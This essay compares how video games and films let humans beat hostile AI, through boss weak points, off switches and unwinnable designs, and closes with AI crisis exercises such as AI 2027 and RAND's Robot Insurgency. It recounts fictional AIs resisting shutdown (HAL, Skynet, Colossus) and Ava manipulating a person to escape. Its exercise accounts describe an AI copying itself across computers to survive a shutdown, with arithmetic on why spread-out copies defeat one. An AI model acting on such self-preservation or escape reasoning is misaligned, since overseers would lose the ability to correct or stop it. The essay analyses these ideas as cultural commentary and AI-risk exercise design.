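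*Portal 2* jokes about bosses' failure to adapt. Its last boss, an AI called Wheatley, has watched recordings of the player killing GLaDOS and says he won't repeat her mistakes. He has put up shields and removed the surfaces that can hold portals. But the designers gave him a different weak point, a pipe in his room carrying paint that makes new portal surfaces. The player gets him to break it with one of his own bombs. Test players were confused about what to do, so the team had players break paint pipes one level earlier, according to Portal Wiki's *Portal 2 developer commentary*.

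Players may find repetitive behaviour easier to accept from a computer than from a person. In *Always Already Monsters*, Švelch describes Dr. Steinman, a surgeon in *BioShock* with an elaborate history of pride and ambition. In the fight, he is a stronger version of the ordinary enemies, with a machine gun and the same repetitive attacks. *BioShock*'s writers explained such behaviour by making the city's inhabitants deranged addicts. A computer villain seems to need no such explanation, because people expect machines to be rigid. But rigidity doesn't suit SHODAN or GLaDOS, whose stories depend on their being cunning.

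### An AI with nothing to fight

The main weakness of THEIA, an AI in the 2026 James Bond game *007 First Light*, is that it is often wrong. The British intelligence service MI6 relies on this quantum supercomputer to predict threats. On the first mission, Bond succeeds despite the terrible odds THEIA gave him. He later discovers that it has been giving MI6 bad information for years. One of its errors framed three elite agents and led MI6 to close their programme for a time, according to pmjuul in *bond against the machine*.

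The villains are THEIA's creator, Sir Nicholas Webb, and his son Damien. As McCarter (2026) explains in *No, Mr. Bond, I Expect You to Live Forever*, they protect the company's reputation by staging killings and terrorist attacks that make THEIA's false predictions come true. THEIA itself has no hostile plan, but it is dangerous because MI6 trusts it and the Webbs hide its mistakes.

The player therefore can't defeat THEIA by exploiting its weakness. Bond can prove a prediction wrong, but this doesn't stop the men who are sending soldiers to make it come true. The game still has a final boss with the usual phases and vulnerabilities, but he is a human, Damien. According to All Things How's guide to *007 First Light* (2026), Damien attacks MI6's headquarters to steal THEIA's core, and Bond beats him in a three-stage fight that involves taking apart his protective suit.

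Pmjuul thinks fiction should treat AI this way, as a useful but fallible tool rather than a god-like enemy. THEIA is a believable picture of one danger, that people will trust a bad system too much. But we can't learn from it whether people could beat a hostile system that plans well.

### Believable flaws

Designers can give a clever AI villain a weakness without making it unrealistic. Clever people are often vain or careless, and even real programs that play games better than any human have had weaknesses that people could exploit.

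A useful test of a boss's flaw is whether it would still be there if the game didn't need a boss fight. Some of GLaDOS's flaws pass this test. Wolpaw told Sheffield (2008), in *Still Alive*, that his one big rule was to write her as if she were a person. He wanted players to see their actions cause her emotional pain. In a review also called *Still Alive*, emshort (2008) agreed with another reviewer that the game does well in gradually revealing her insanity and loneliness. Someone like that might well taunt an intruder instead of getting rid of her.

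The incinerator is harder to classify. It makes sense as a safeguard that the company installed, like the red phone in the same room. In the story, an employee had to sit beside the phone and call for help if GLaDOS seemed to be becoming "sentient and godlike". The phone's failure makes a good joke. GLaDOS has taken over the building and had plenty of time to disable the incinerator, but it still works because the player needs it.

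Mother Brain's dependence on an energy source is believable too, since any machine needs power. It is much less believable that its fortress would contain the missiles that can destroy that source. SHODAN's contempt for humans could explain why she underestimates the hacker once, but not why she leaves the revival machines switched on after the hacker has come back from the dead.

A believable flaw usually explains why a villain makes a mistake, but a boss fight often needs the villain to repeat it several times where the player can see and exploit it. GLaDOS's arrogance might explain why she fires the first rocket, but she keeps firing because Valve needed the player to hit her again.

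Good writing can make it hard to notice that a boss's weakness exists for the player's benefit. Wolpaw thinks a game tells one story through its dialogue and another through what the player does, and that games are more satisfying when the two are close. In *Portal*, he tried to reduce the difference almost to zero. The better a writer does this, the more the weakness seems part of the machine's personality.

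## Off switches and final battles in games and films

A weak point gives the player a way to win, but the player still has to fight. Some stories about hostile machines instead give the hero an off switch, which is a single device, code or act that disables the machine.

Final battles and off switches differ most when the machine is very strong. If Valve had made GLaDOS twice as tough, the player would have needed twice as many rocket hits to destroy her. But an off switch works no matter how strong the machine is. Someone who has reached a computer's plug can pull it whether the computer controls one laboratory or every missile on Earth.

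Pulling a plug takes a second, so writers usually make the plug hard to reach. They often do this with a final battle, in which the heroes meet the enemy in one place at one time. This helps the heroes a great deal, because they need to succeed only once if the machine exists in only one place. Suppose instead that there are copies of the program in separate places, that the copies can't help each other, and that the heroes have a 90% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if there are ten copies, and about 0.5% if there are fifty.

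Having the final battle at a single time also helps, because the heroes can gather all their allies and will know when the danger is over. They also need something to hit, so storytellers often have them fight a robot or a human henchman instead of the program itself.

### *Horizon Zero Dawn*

*Horizon Zero Dawn*, which the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games released in 2017, contains a machine disaster that nobody could stop and an AI villain that the player defeats. The game takes place about a thousand years from now in the American West, where people live in tribes and animal-like machines roam. The player controls Aloy, a young hunter who gradually learns what happened to the old civilization.

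In the PlayStation game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, Ted Faro's company builds war robots that can copy themselves and use living matter as fuel. A glitch makes a swarm of them ignore human commands, and there is no override to stop them, according to Sony's summary of the story. Faro thinks hacking into the swarm might take decades, according to the games site Push Square, but Elisabet Sobeck, the roboticist he asks for help, works out that the robots will strip the Earth of life in 15 months. By then the swarm is also too big to fight by ordinary means, according to Digital Trends.

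People fought it anyway. A military plan called Operation Enduring Victory sent the world's civilians against the robots to buy time for Project Zero Dawn, supposedly a secret superweapon. Aloy discovers that there was no superweapon and that the civilians had died for an off switch nobody was making. Sobeck had no hope of stopping the swarm and was building GAIA, an AI that would bring life back after everything had died.

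Screen Rant puts the end of all life at about 2068 and says GAIA broke the swarm's encryption in the 23rd century, so the real shutdown code came more than 130 years too late to save anyone. GAIA then repaired the land and seas and raised a new generation of humans from frozen embryos.

The villain of Aloy's own time is HADES, originally the part of GAIA meant to wipe the planet clean if an attempt to restore life went wrong. About twenty years before the main story, a signal of unknown origin turned HADES into an independent AI. GAIA destroyed itself to keep HADES from taking over, but HADES escaped by moving its program into a battered war machine, according to Inverse. It now wants to capture the Spire, a tower that once helped broadcast the shutdown codes, and use it to wake the swarm.

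Unlike the swarm, HADES has an off switch. Sobeck had built an override into GAIA for emergencies, and Game Rant says GAIA had asked for one. Aloy finds this override in the ruins of GAIA's headquarters and takes it to the final battle, where an army of cultists and machines is attacking the city of Meridian. At the Spire, HADES orders a huge machine called a Deathbringer to attack her, and the player has to destroy it in an ordinary boss fight. Aloy then drives a spear carrying the override into the metal shell around HADES, and the signal stops.

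The cleverer machine is the easier one to beat in this game. HADES bargains with a man called Sylens, uses him to create a cult, and orders Aloy's death before she knows it exists, while the swarm has no plan beyond feeding and multiplying. The swarm's robots can be beaten individually, and Aloy defeats one revived by the cultists near the start of her journey. People lost to the swarm because it had so many robots, left so little time and had no override. HADES is a single program in a single shell, and its plan depends on a tower that Aloy can reach.

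Aloy also has to stop HADES before the signal wakes the swarm, and the player has already seen what would happen if she failed. She wins by preventing a second catastrophe, and nothing in her victory suggests that she could have ended one already under way.

Even the victory over HADES is incomplete. After the battle, Sylens secretly traps what is left of the AI in a lantern-like cage to question it.

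### *Mass Effect 3*

In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), by the Canadian developer BioWare, the superweapon is real. The enemies are the Reapers, intelligent machine starships that return every 50,000 years to destroy the galaxy's advanced civilizations. They overrun Earth at the start of the game. The player, as Commander Shepard, spends most of the story persuading rival species to help build and protect the Crucible, a gigantic weapon based on plans from earlier civilizations.

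Windows Central's *Mass Effect 3's ending revisited* says BioWare made the Reapers "too powerful to beat conventionally". Shepard can defeat some of the smaller ones, but mostly fights their ground troops. The largest are about two kilometres long, and the designers thought a direct fight between one and a soldier would be implausible.

Near the end, Shepard meets the AI that created the Reapers, and it explains what the Crucible can do. The Crucible makes the Reapers' strength irrelevant, but every way of using it does terrible harm. Shepard can destroy the Reapers, but this also kills every other AI in the galaxy, including some of Shepard's friends. Shepard can instead give up a human body and become the mind that controls the Reapers. The third choice merges all living things with machines, without asking them.

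BioWare considered ending *Mass Effect 3* with a boss fight against the Illusive Man, a human villain altered by Reaper technology. *Mass Effect 3 Almost Had a Reaper-Fied Illusive Man* (Pepito, 2021) reports this from an interview with lead writer Mac Walters. Producer Mike Gamble said the team dropped the idea because too many games end that way, according to Softpedia's *Original Mass Effect 3 Ending Involved Illusive Man Boss Fight*. Gameranx reports that the team found it predictable and too "video gamey".

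Many Mass Effect 3 players missed having a final boss fight. The last enemy they shot was an ordinary soldier with a shield, whom they named Marauder Shields and jokingly praised for trying to save them from seeing the ending. One fan sent BioWare 400 cupcakes that were all vanilla but had red, blue or green icing to represent the three endings.

Fans had put about 200 hours into the three *Mass Effect* games and expected their decisions to matter. A player could settle a war between two species, the geth and the quarians, but this only slightly raised a score for military strength, which a few rounds of the online mode also raised.

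In June 2012, BioWare released a free Extended Cut that explained the endings more fully and added a fourth choice, in which Shepard refuses to use the Crucible and the Reapers win. Windows Central calls this a rebuke to players who thought they could beat the Reapers in a straight fight. This outcome fits the rest of the story, since BioWare had told players for three games that the Reapers were too strong.

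The Extended Cut also made the victories more triumphant. In *Why You should Never Ask for a New Ending*, Juul quotes a long speech from it about how "we won" by working together, and calls the writing "sort of terrible". He had accepted the original ending because the events were so vast in scale that he didn't expect every small decision to affect them. But he acknowledges that other players wanted the kind of summing-up he disliked.

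Many players felt cheated by the original ending even though they had beaten the Reapers. Any off switch in a game carries this risk, because the device can seem to have done the player's job. But the anger doesn't prove that a game needs a final boss, since the ending also had plot holes and gave players little information about what happened to the characters they cared about.

### Films in which people stop the machine

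In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the astronaut Dave Bowman shuts down the computer HAL without a final battle. HAL controls a spaceship, including its doors and the machines that keep its hibernating astronauts alive. After HAL has killed everyone else aboard, Bowman gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock without a helmet. He enters the room that holds HAL's memory and disconnects it piece by piece. HAL can't fight back because it can only talk in that room. It says that it is afraid, and its speech slows as it sings a song it learned when it was new. The rest of the film follows Bowman to his encounter with an alien intelligence.

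HAL starts killing after it learns that the crew might switch it off. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. Skynet, the military AI in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), attacks for a similar reason. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* recounts that Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

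The heroes of *Terminator 2* try to prevent Skynet from being created. They blow up the laboratory that is developing its forerunner. A chip from a robot sent back from the future inspired the research, so they also drop the chip into molten steel. A friendly robot then has itself lowered into the steel because its head contains another such chip.

The final battle, though, is against the T-1000, a shape-changing robot that has come from the future to kill John Connor, the boy who will lead the human resistance. It also ends up in the molten steel. Its defeat saves John but has no bearing on whether anyone builds Skynet. Slow Boring notes that fights with androids take up most of these films, although the real AI disaster, a nuclear war, happens offscreen.

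John's mother, Sarah, hopes that destroying one research programme will prevent the war. Slow Boring calls this naive, since rival militaries would go on building similar systems. *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) also treats her hope as mistaken, since her attack has only delayed Skynet. An older John hurries to a mountain bunker expecting to destroy Skynet's core, but he finds only an old fallout shelter. Skynet is software running on computers all over the world, so it has no core. The missiles launch while John is underground.

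*The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) has a final battle, but the humans never defeat the machines that rule the Earth. When the last human city is about to fall, the hero, Neo, offers the machines a deal. A program called Smith has escaped their control and is taking over the Matrix, the simulated world in which they keep most people. Neo will stop Smith if the machines make peace. He fights Smith and finally lets Smith take him over, which lets the machines destroy Smith through Neo's connection to them. They keep their promise and withdraw. But the machines are still far stronger than the humans, and the truce will last only as long as the machines choose to honour it.

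The villain of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, an AI that has spread through the world's computer networks and is seizing countries' nuclear arsenals one by one. It has no single location, so the heroes have to trap it in one place. Ethan Hunt, played by Tom Cruise, recovers the Entity's original source code from a sunken submarine to use with the poison pill, a program written by a colleague. The team plans to trick the Entity into entering a small storage drive in a secure data vault, where another member has to pull the drive out within a fraction of a second.

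The human villain, Gabriel, has the poison pill, and Hunt has to chase him from one biplane to another to get it. The Entity has no body, so Gabriel gives Hunt someone to fight. The newsletter Stat Significant joked that the Entity's only weakness was Tom Cruise. In the plot, Hunt can defeat it because the scriptwriters found a way to put a program spread across the world into one object that a person can hold.

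### Films in which the machine wins

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can sabotage it or reach its off switch. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet computer and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut that connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it.

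Colossus's creator, Charles Forbin, later joins a plan to disarm the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, which would make the computer harmless without anyone having to enter the mountain. But Colossus has noticed the plan, and it explodes two missiles in their silos and tells the world that it will now rule. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes its aim as imprisoning humanity to end conflict. At the end of the film, Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and he answers that he never will.

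*Ex Machina* (2014) has almost no battle. Ava is a humanlike robot whose maker, Nathan, keeps her locked in a remote house. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. Ava leads Caleb to believe that she cares about him, and he secretly reprograms the house so that its doors will open. Nathan breaks off Ava's forearm with a metal bar, but another robot stabs him from behind, and then Ava stabs him too. She leaves Caleb trapped in the house and takes the helicopter meant for him. Ava might well have lost a fair fight with Nathan, but she escapes because Caleb, who could have helped keep her locked up, wanted to let her out.

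Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how films or games about AI end. Stat Significant used a model to search more than 24,000 film summaries for AI characters and classify their relationships with humans, but a count of villains doesn't show how many of them lose. Scott and Yampolskiy say that in most screen stories about AI failure, a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. They don't say how often it succeeds. According to Verdict, "humanity comes out on top" in two 2020s films, *T.I.M.* and *Atlas*, but two films are too few to establish a proportion.

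The website Fictionphile estimates that "full AI doom" occurs in roughly one in nine films, depending on how one classifies a few recent cases. People don't necessarily win in the other eight. In *Colossus*, humanity survives but loses its freedom. In *Ex Machina*, the machine wins completely, but most of the world doesn't know that anything has happened. *The Matrix Revolutions* ends in a draw that favours the machines. A count would depend heavily on how its compiler classified these endings.

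### Why films and games reach similar endings

A film can end in defeat and still work. The audience of *Colossus* sees the whole story even though Forbin loses, and doesn't have to replay a scene until he wins. When people do beat the machine, the filmmakers chose that ending, often to suit a genre and please a large audience. Fictionphile suggests that mainstream stories usually need catharsis and "someone to win". Many *Mission: Impossible* viewers would have been unhappy to see the Entity destroy the world. But filmmakers can break this commercial habit. *Terminator 3* was an expensive film, and it ends with a nuclear war.

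Victory in a game depends on what the player does, and a retry undoes most defeats. If Aloy dies at the Spire, HADES doesn't go on to wake the swarm, so losing to the Deathbringer can't end *Horizon* the way Forbin's defeat ends *Colossus*. Sony's summary of the story describes only the successful attempt.

Game writers who want a defeat to last can place it outside the fight. Guerrilla put the swarm's victory in the distant past, where Aloy can learn about it but can't change it. BioWare let the player choose the Reapers' victory in a conversation. Even this defeat is easy to undo, since a player who regrets refusing the Crucible can reload and use it.

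Players can also spend 200 hours preparing for a final battle, which creates an expectation that people watching Bowman disconnect HAL don't have. Uncanny Magazine describes the fantasy of *Mass Effect* as being a hero who can "truly save the day". *An End, Once and for All* (Pagel, 2023) argues that controversies over games arise when players feel they have lost agency and control. That would help explain why players could win the war against the Reapers and still be furious.

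Hunt and Aloy both save the world, but viewers and players experience their victories differently. Hunt's team has a fraction of a second to catch the Entity and succeeds on the only attempt the film shows, which makes a very unlikely success look like the natural result of courage and skill. A player controlling Aloy might lose to the Deathbringer ten times before winning.

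## Games in which the machine cannot simply be beaten

Game developers who want the menace of a film like *Colossus* also have to keep people playing, and they have tried withholding different things from the player. Players can finish *Alien: Isolation* but can't kill the alien. The writer Harlan Ellison wanted *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* to be impossible to win. Players can reach an ending in *SOMA* and *Universal Paperclips*, but doing so doesn't make them heroes. Researchers who run crisis exercises about AI withhold the most, because they don't promise that the players' side can win.

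### An enemy the player can't kill

*Alien: Isolation* (2014), by the British studio Creative Assembly, is a horror game that recreates the world of Ridley Scott's 1979 film *Alien*. The player controls Amanda Ripley, the daughter of the film's heroine, on the space station Sevastopol. A huge alien is hunting there, and no weapon can kill it. Ripley can distract it with makeshift gadgets or drive it off for a while, but mostly she has to hide. She carries a motion tracker that shows roughly where the alien is, but the alien can hear it beeping.

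The player can't beat the alien in this game. It is an animal in the story, so it isn't an AI character, although game AI controls it. The station's androids are AI characters, and the player can destroy them.

Alistair Hope, the creative director of *Alien: Isolation*, wanted players to feel what audiences of *Alien* had felt in 1979. The film's makers could script every appearance of the creature, but a player might run into it anywhere, at any time. Hope explained in TechRadar's *Design nightmare* that his team therefore gave the alien senses for tracking the player, so that nobody would know what it would do next.

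Andy Bray, the lead AI programmer, described the system in a 2016 talk, almost two years after the game came out. Švelch draws on that talk in *Should the Monster Play Fair?* (2020) to explain the two modules that control the alien.

One module runs the alien's body, using simulated senses and a behaviour tree, which is a branching set of actions with conditions that trigger them. If the alien hears a noise, it runs to search the source, and if it notices Ripley, it attacks. The developers reportedly also put sensors on the back of its head so players couldn't sneak around behind it.

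The alien also seems to learn, although the software learns nothing from the player. A player who keeps hiding in lockers may find that the alien starts looking inside them. The developers wrote all of its behaviours in advance, and the game unlocks some of them as it goes on.

The other module, the Director, monitors the whole game and is meant to keep it tense. When the alien fails to find Ripley, or she chases it away, it climbs into the ceiling vents and the player gets a rest. The Director tracks the player's situation with a measure called the menace gauge. If the gauge stays low for a set time, the Director gives the alien a hint about where the player is, and the alien comes back.

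Players can survive because the Director, which always has Ripley's exact position, gives the alien only a rough hint of it. The alien goes to the right area and then has to find her with its own senses. If the Director passed on her exact position, hiding would be useless. The Director holds back information much as the *Warcraft* software held back soldiers.

### Telepathy, teleporting and tethers

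Creative Assembly didn't mention the Director when it released the game, so players had to work out why the alien kept finding them. Švelch studied the theories they posted on three internet forums between October 2014 and October 2017. One forum belonged to Steam, the main online shop for PC games. Another, AVPGalaxy, was for fans of the *Alien* and *Predator* series, and the third, RPGCodex, was for players who often complained that modern games had become too simple. He found 88 relevant threads on the first two forums and 35 relevant pages in one long thread on the third, then chose 42 posts to code by theme.

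Some players accused the alien of being psychic. They accepted that it was bigger, faster and stronger than Ripley, but thought it should have no more information than they did. One compared the game to hide-and-seek against someone who already knew the hiding place. These players were right that the alien was getting help. Few people paid attention when, about a week after release, a Steam user who was probably a programmer deduced that something must be sending the alien towards the player from time to time, because otherwise it would turn up much less often.

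Other players thought the alien was teleporting, and posted videos in which it disappeared from the motion tracker and then surprised Ripley from behind. They were mostly wrong. The tracker has a short range and the alien is very fast. The developers say they teleport it only twice in the game, to position it for scenes that the player watches.

Players also suspected that the game kept the alien from wandering too far from Ripley. Several compared this to "rubber banding" in racing games, where computer-controlled cars slow down when they are ahead and speed up when they are behind. The suspicion had some basis, since people who examined the game's files later found settings that control how far the alien roams from the player.

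Švelch divides the players into two camps, simulationists and experientialists. Simulationists wanted the alien to be like a real animal loose on the station, moving continuously through it and knowing only what it could sense. Experientialists cared more about what it felt like to meet the alien, and they didn't mind if the developers used tricks. One experientialist pointed out that Ellen Ripley, the heroine of the film, was unlikely to have felt "fairly treated" either.

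Simulationists wrote most of the posts, but Švelch warns that they may not have been more common among players. They had more to complain about and more puzzles to solve. The 42 posts were chosen because they discussed the alien's behaviour, so we can learn from them what kinds of objections players had, but not how many players had each one.

The three main complaints were about how the alien found the player, not that the player couldn't kill it. Nobody in Švelch's material criticised the fake learning, though it made the alien more dangerous, perhaps because an animal might plausibly learn to check lockers. These players could accept an enemy stronger than themselves if it followed rules they could discover. In terms from Švelch's earlier work, they wanted a contained monster, while Creative Assembly was trying to make a sublime one by hiding the rules.

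Some players did want to be rid of the alien. The first modification anyone requested was one that removed it, and a version was available by 1 November 2014, less than four weeks after the game's release. Other players mocked this, but fans of the film enjoyed exploring the empty station as an "Alien museum".

The most popular modification, *Unpredictable Alien*, instead loosened the tether and let the alien roam more widely. People downloaded it about 20,000 times. Some players thought the alien behaved more naturally, but the change also disrupted tactics they had relied on, and one user found the alien "too unpredictable". Its behaviour depended on so many other parts of the game that nobody could simply remove the tether.

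### The game that Harlan Ellison wanted nobody to win

Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967) is about AM, a military computer that has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive for 109 years to torture. AM prevents them from killing themselves but doesn't foresee that they might kill each other. Two of the prisoners, Ted and Ellen, kill the other three, and then Ted kills Ellen. Before he can kill himself, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless blob that can't die.

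In 1995, the publisher Cyberdreams turned the story into an adventure game, in which the player explores, talks to characters and solves puzzles. In Toperzer's *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (2013), Ellison recalled telling the makers "right from the get-go" that he would create a game you couldn't win. When they protested that this wasn't fair, he replied that he didn't care about the people who would play it.

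Maher's essay *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (2021) supports Ellison's account, although Ellison was remembering a project from two decades earlier and enjoyed being outrageous. According to Maher, Ellison at first insisted on keeping the story's ending, partly because an unwinnable game amused him and partly because he thought the story's moral was to do the right thing even when you will be terribly punished for it.

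His co-designer, David Sears, talked him out of it. In *What Is I Have No Mouth, And I Must Scream?* (Cork, 2012), Sears says he told Ellison that a game couldn't have "only negative, punishing endings". He proposed an ending in which humanity got another chance, and pointed out that in Ellison's universe people might well ruin that one too. There was also a commercial reason for the change. Maher writes that Infocom had released an adventure game with a tragic ending in 1983, and players complained so much that nobody had tried another.

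Ellison wanted an unwinnable game, but the one Cyberdreams published can be won. AM puts each of the five prisoners through a scenario based on the worst part of that person's past. If they face what they did and behave better this time, one of them can enter AM's mind and shut it down. A prisoner who dies during a scenario goes back to a cage, and the player can try again.

One prisoner, Gorrister, feels guilty because he had his wife committed to a mental institution. He finds her and her mother hanging from meat hooks and has to take them down, a pun on letting them off the hook. Ellison was proud of this puzzle and told the producer, David Mullich, that no one would think of the solution. Mullich had to explain that players would try it first, because they click on everything.

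The puzzle also shows that by agreeing to a good ending, Ellison lost a way to test whether players would do the right thing for its own sake. In his story, Ted kills the others out of mercy and suffers forever because of it. In the game, good behaviour helps the player reach the best ending, so a player might forgive Gorrister's wife just to win. Punishing good behaviour would have preserved the test, but more players might have quit.

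Even in the best ending, four of the five prisoners die. According to Cobbett's column *I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream*, their deaths make it possible for a group of people frozen on the moon, whom the player can discover, to perhaps resettle the Earth. If the player makes mistakes in the last chapter, the surviving character becomes the blob from the story. The published game can be won, though Ellison was still saying in 2013 that "in a sense" nobody could win. He may have meant that nobody gets out unharmed.

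Ellison had wanted the game to be unwinnable, and censorship accidentally made it so in Germany and France. One of the prisoners, Nimdok, had worked as a doctor in a Nazi concentration camp, and the German and French releases left out his scenario, which is set there. Cobbett reports that the best ending requires Nimdok, so players in those countries couldn't win.

### Fighting an AI that has already won

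*AI War: Fleet Command* (2009), a strategy game by the American studio Arcen Games, begins after humanity has lost a war against the machines. AI forces guard every planet, and the few surviving humans are captives, except for a small resistance that the player commands. The game's Steam description includes the player's orders: "You are outgunned. You are massively outnumbered. You must win."

The resistance has a chance only because the AIs aren't paying attention to it. They think the war is over and have turned to threats or opportunities outside the galaxy. According to Kotaku's summary, a player who draws too much attention will face their full strength.

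The game measures this attention with a number called AI Progress, which rises when the player captures planets. As it rises, the AIs send more and stronger ships. In most strategy games, a player wins by taking as much territory as possible, but here that would make the AIs too strong to fight. The player has to choose a few planets worth capturing, build up a fleet, and then destroy the headquarters of the two AIs.

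The enemy in this game is run by game AI and is also an AI character in the story. Its restraint is part of that story, so Arcen, unlike the *Warcraft* developers, could tell players from the start that the enemy was able to crush them but hadn't bothered to.

Humanity has lost the war before the game begins, but the player can still win. A victorious AI might believably neglect a few survivors, but it is less believable that it would keep responding in measured steps while they captured planets and prepared to attack its headquarters. Even this enemy's attention follows known rules, since the player can see the number that tracks it rise and plan around it.

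### Games that don't make the player a hero

*SOMA* (2015), by the Swedish studio Frictional Games, lets the player kill the AI but doesn't present this as a victory. The game takes place in a research station at the bottom of the Atlantic after a comet destroyed life on the surface. The player controls Simon Jarrett, who had a brain scan in Toronto in 2015 and wakes up in the station about ninety years later. He eventually learns that he is a copy of that scan in an artificial body.

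An AI called the WAU maintains the station and is meant to keep people alive, but it defines a living person very broadly. It keeps dying people going with machinery, reanimates corpses, and puts copies of human minds into robots that don't know what they are. The WAU fits the definition of a misaligned AI, though it doesn't hate anyone.

Some of the WAU's creations have become monsters. Simon can't fight them, so he has to sneak past or run away. Near the end of the game, he reaches the heart of the WAU and can poison it, but the player can also choose to walk past. Frictional never says which choice is right, and the main story ends the same way after either one.

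That ending depends on the Ark, a satellite that contains a simulated world and copies of human minds. Simon launches it into space and expects to wake up on board. A copy of him does, but the Simon the player has been controlling is left alone at the bottom of the sea. The player has achieved the game's goal and preserved something of humanity, but the character gets no reward, and the WAU was never the main obstacle.

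In 2017 Frictional added a "Safe Mode" to *SOMA*, in which the monsters are still present but can't kill Simon. People could now play a horror game about a dangerous AI without any risk of losing. This worked because the game's most disturbing question, whether a copy of a person is that person, doesn't depend on how well the player hides from the monsters.

In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game by the American designer Frank Lantz, the player is an AI that makes paperclips and eventually turns all the matter in the universe into them. The player is the dangerous machine, so there is no boss to beat, and winning the game involves destroying humanity.

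### What it costs to withhold a victory

*Alien: Isolation* sold worse than its publisher, Sega, had hoped, and Sega did not commission a sequel at the time. Švelch says it is difficult to tell whether the alien's AI affected sales, but he thinks the weak sales may have made publishers less keen on powerful enemies that keep returning. Creative Assembly, the game's developer, announced in 2024 that it was working on a sequel.

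Only 15.1% of players who owned the game on PlayStation had finished it by January 2015, three months after its release. Many people abandon ordinary games too, so this figure would mean more alongside the completion rate of a similar game whose monster the player could kill.

The sales of *I Have No Mouth* are even weaker evidence. Maher reports that Mullich estimates it sold about 40,000 copies, although *Computer Gaming World* named it Adventure Game of the Year. But the game that was sold had a good ending, so its sales can't show how Ellison's unwinnable version would have done.

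A clearer drawback of an unkillable enemy is that players can't end the danger or make visible progress by killing it, as they can with an ordinary monster. The alien comes back, and some reviewers found the repeated encounters annoying. Creative Assembly had to send the alien into the vents to let players rest, and had to give them other signs of progress, such as completing tasks and reaching new parts of the station.

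In return, the studio could keep players afraid of one creature for a whole game. If Ripley could kill the alien, a player who had done it once would find the next alien much less frightening. Frictional withheld a hero's ending, which gave players more reason to think about the Simon they left behind than they would have had after saving everyone.

Like the endless arcade games, these commercial games all leave the player something to achieve. Ripley can get off the station, Simon can launch the Ark, and the resistance can destroy the AIs' headquarters.

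### Exercises with no promised win

People who run crisis exercises have less reason to protect players from failure. They want to learn what could go wrong and what people would need to prevent it, so a defeat can be as useful to them as a win.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs an exercise based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research and surpass humans by the end of 2027. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, about a cyberattack by AI systems that nobody controls. Both exercises have players and rules, but their designers did not make sure that players could win.

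| | AI 2027 exercise | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Players per run | 8 to 14 | 10 to 16 |
| Players' roles | Political leaders, other influential groups and the AI itself | Senior officials who advise the US president |
| Who controls the AI | A player, after dice have set its values | The researchers, who wrote its actions in advance |
| Who decides the outcome | The players, through their choices, with a facilitator guiding play | Nobody, because the exercise stops after two rounds of advice |

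The AI 2027 exercise starts in an imagined April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project reports running the exercise more than 30 times, with players who included researchers from AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. A few have led to a world war.

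Steven Adler played the AI in one run, which he describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He had to roll dice at the start to determine his character's values, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and his character became more capable as the game went on.

Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than his, which is a serious limitation of any exercise in which a person plays the AI. If the human side wins, it has beaten only a clever person. A defeat isn't conclusive either, because the people playing governments have only a few hours to invent policies that real governments might prepare over years.

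In another run, in Washington, D.C., the players included well-known AI experts and former government officials. According to one participant, the AI turned against people so openly that nobody could miss the warning. The players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but they still judged that they had lost.

The players took a few months to shut down every system they knew about. By then, a very capable AI had escaped and was hiding on a few computers. Even a large shutdown might not be enough, although pulling the plug usually works in films. If an AI has copied itself onto 1,000 computers and people turn off 99% of them, ten copies are still running, and each can make more.

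Nobody played out what happened next. In the discussion at the end, most players agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to regain power. The defeat was therefore the players' prediction, which we know about from one person's recollection. They might have predicted something else if the shutdown had taken days instead of months. They had also turned off every other AI that might have helped them fight the one that escaped.

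RAND's players had even less control over events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency that began in the spring of 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

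In the first round, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that act on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown. The researchers had written both rounds in advance, so even excellent advice in the first couldn't prevent the second.

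The players first had to identify their enemy, which a player facing a boss never has to do. They thought that if China had launched the attack, the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. Doing both would be very hard, so the players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

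The players also wanted an off switch, but in all four runs they questioned whether the government could shut down so many vehicles, robots and other systems, most of which belong to private companies. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, because a machine under the attackers' control might not respond to a shutdown command. Players' ideas for attacking the AI ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

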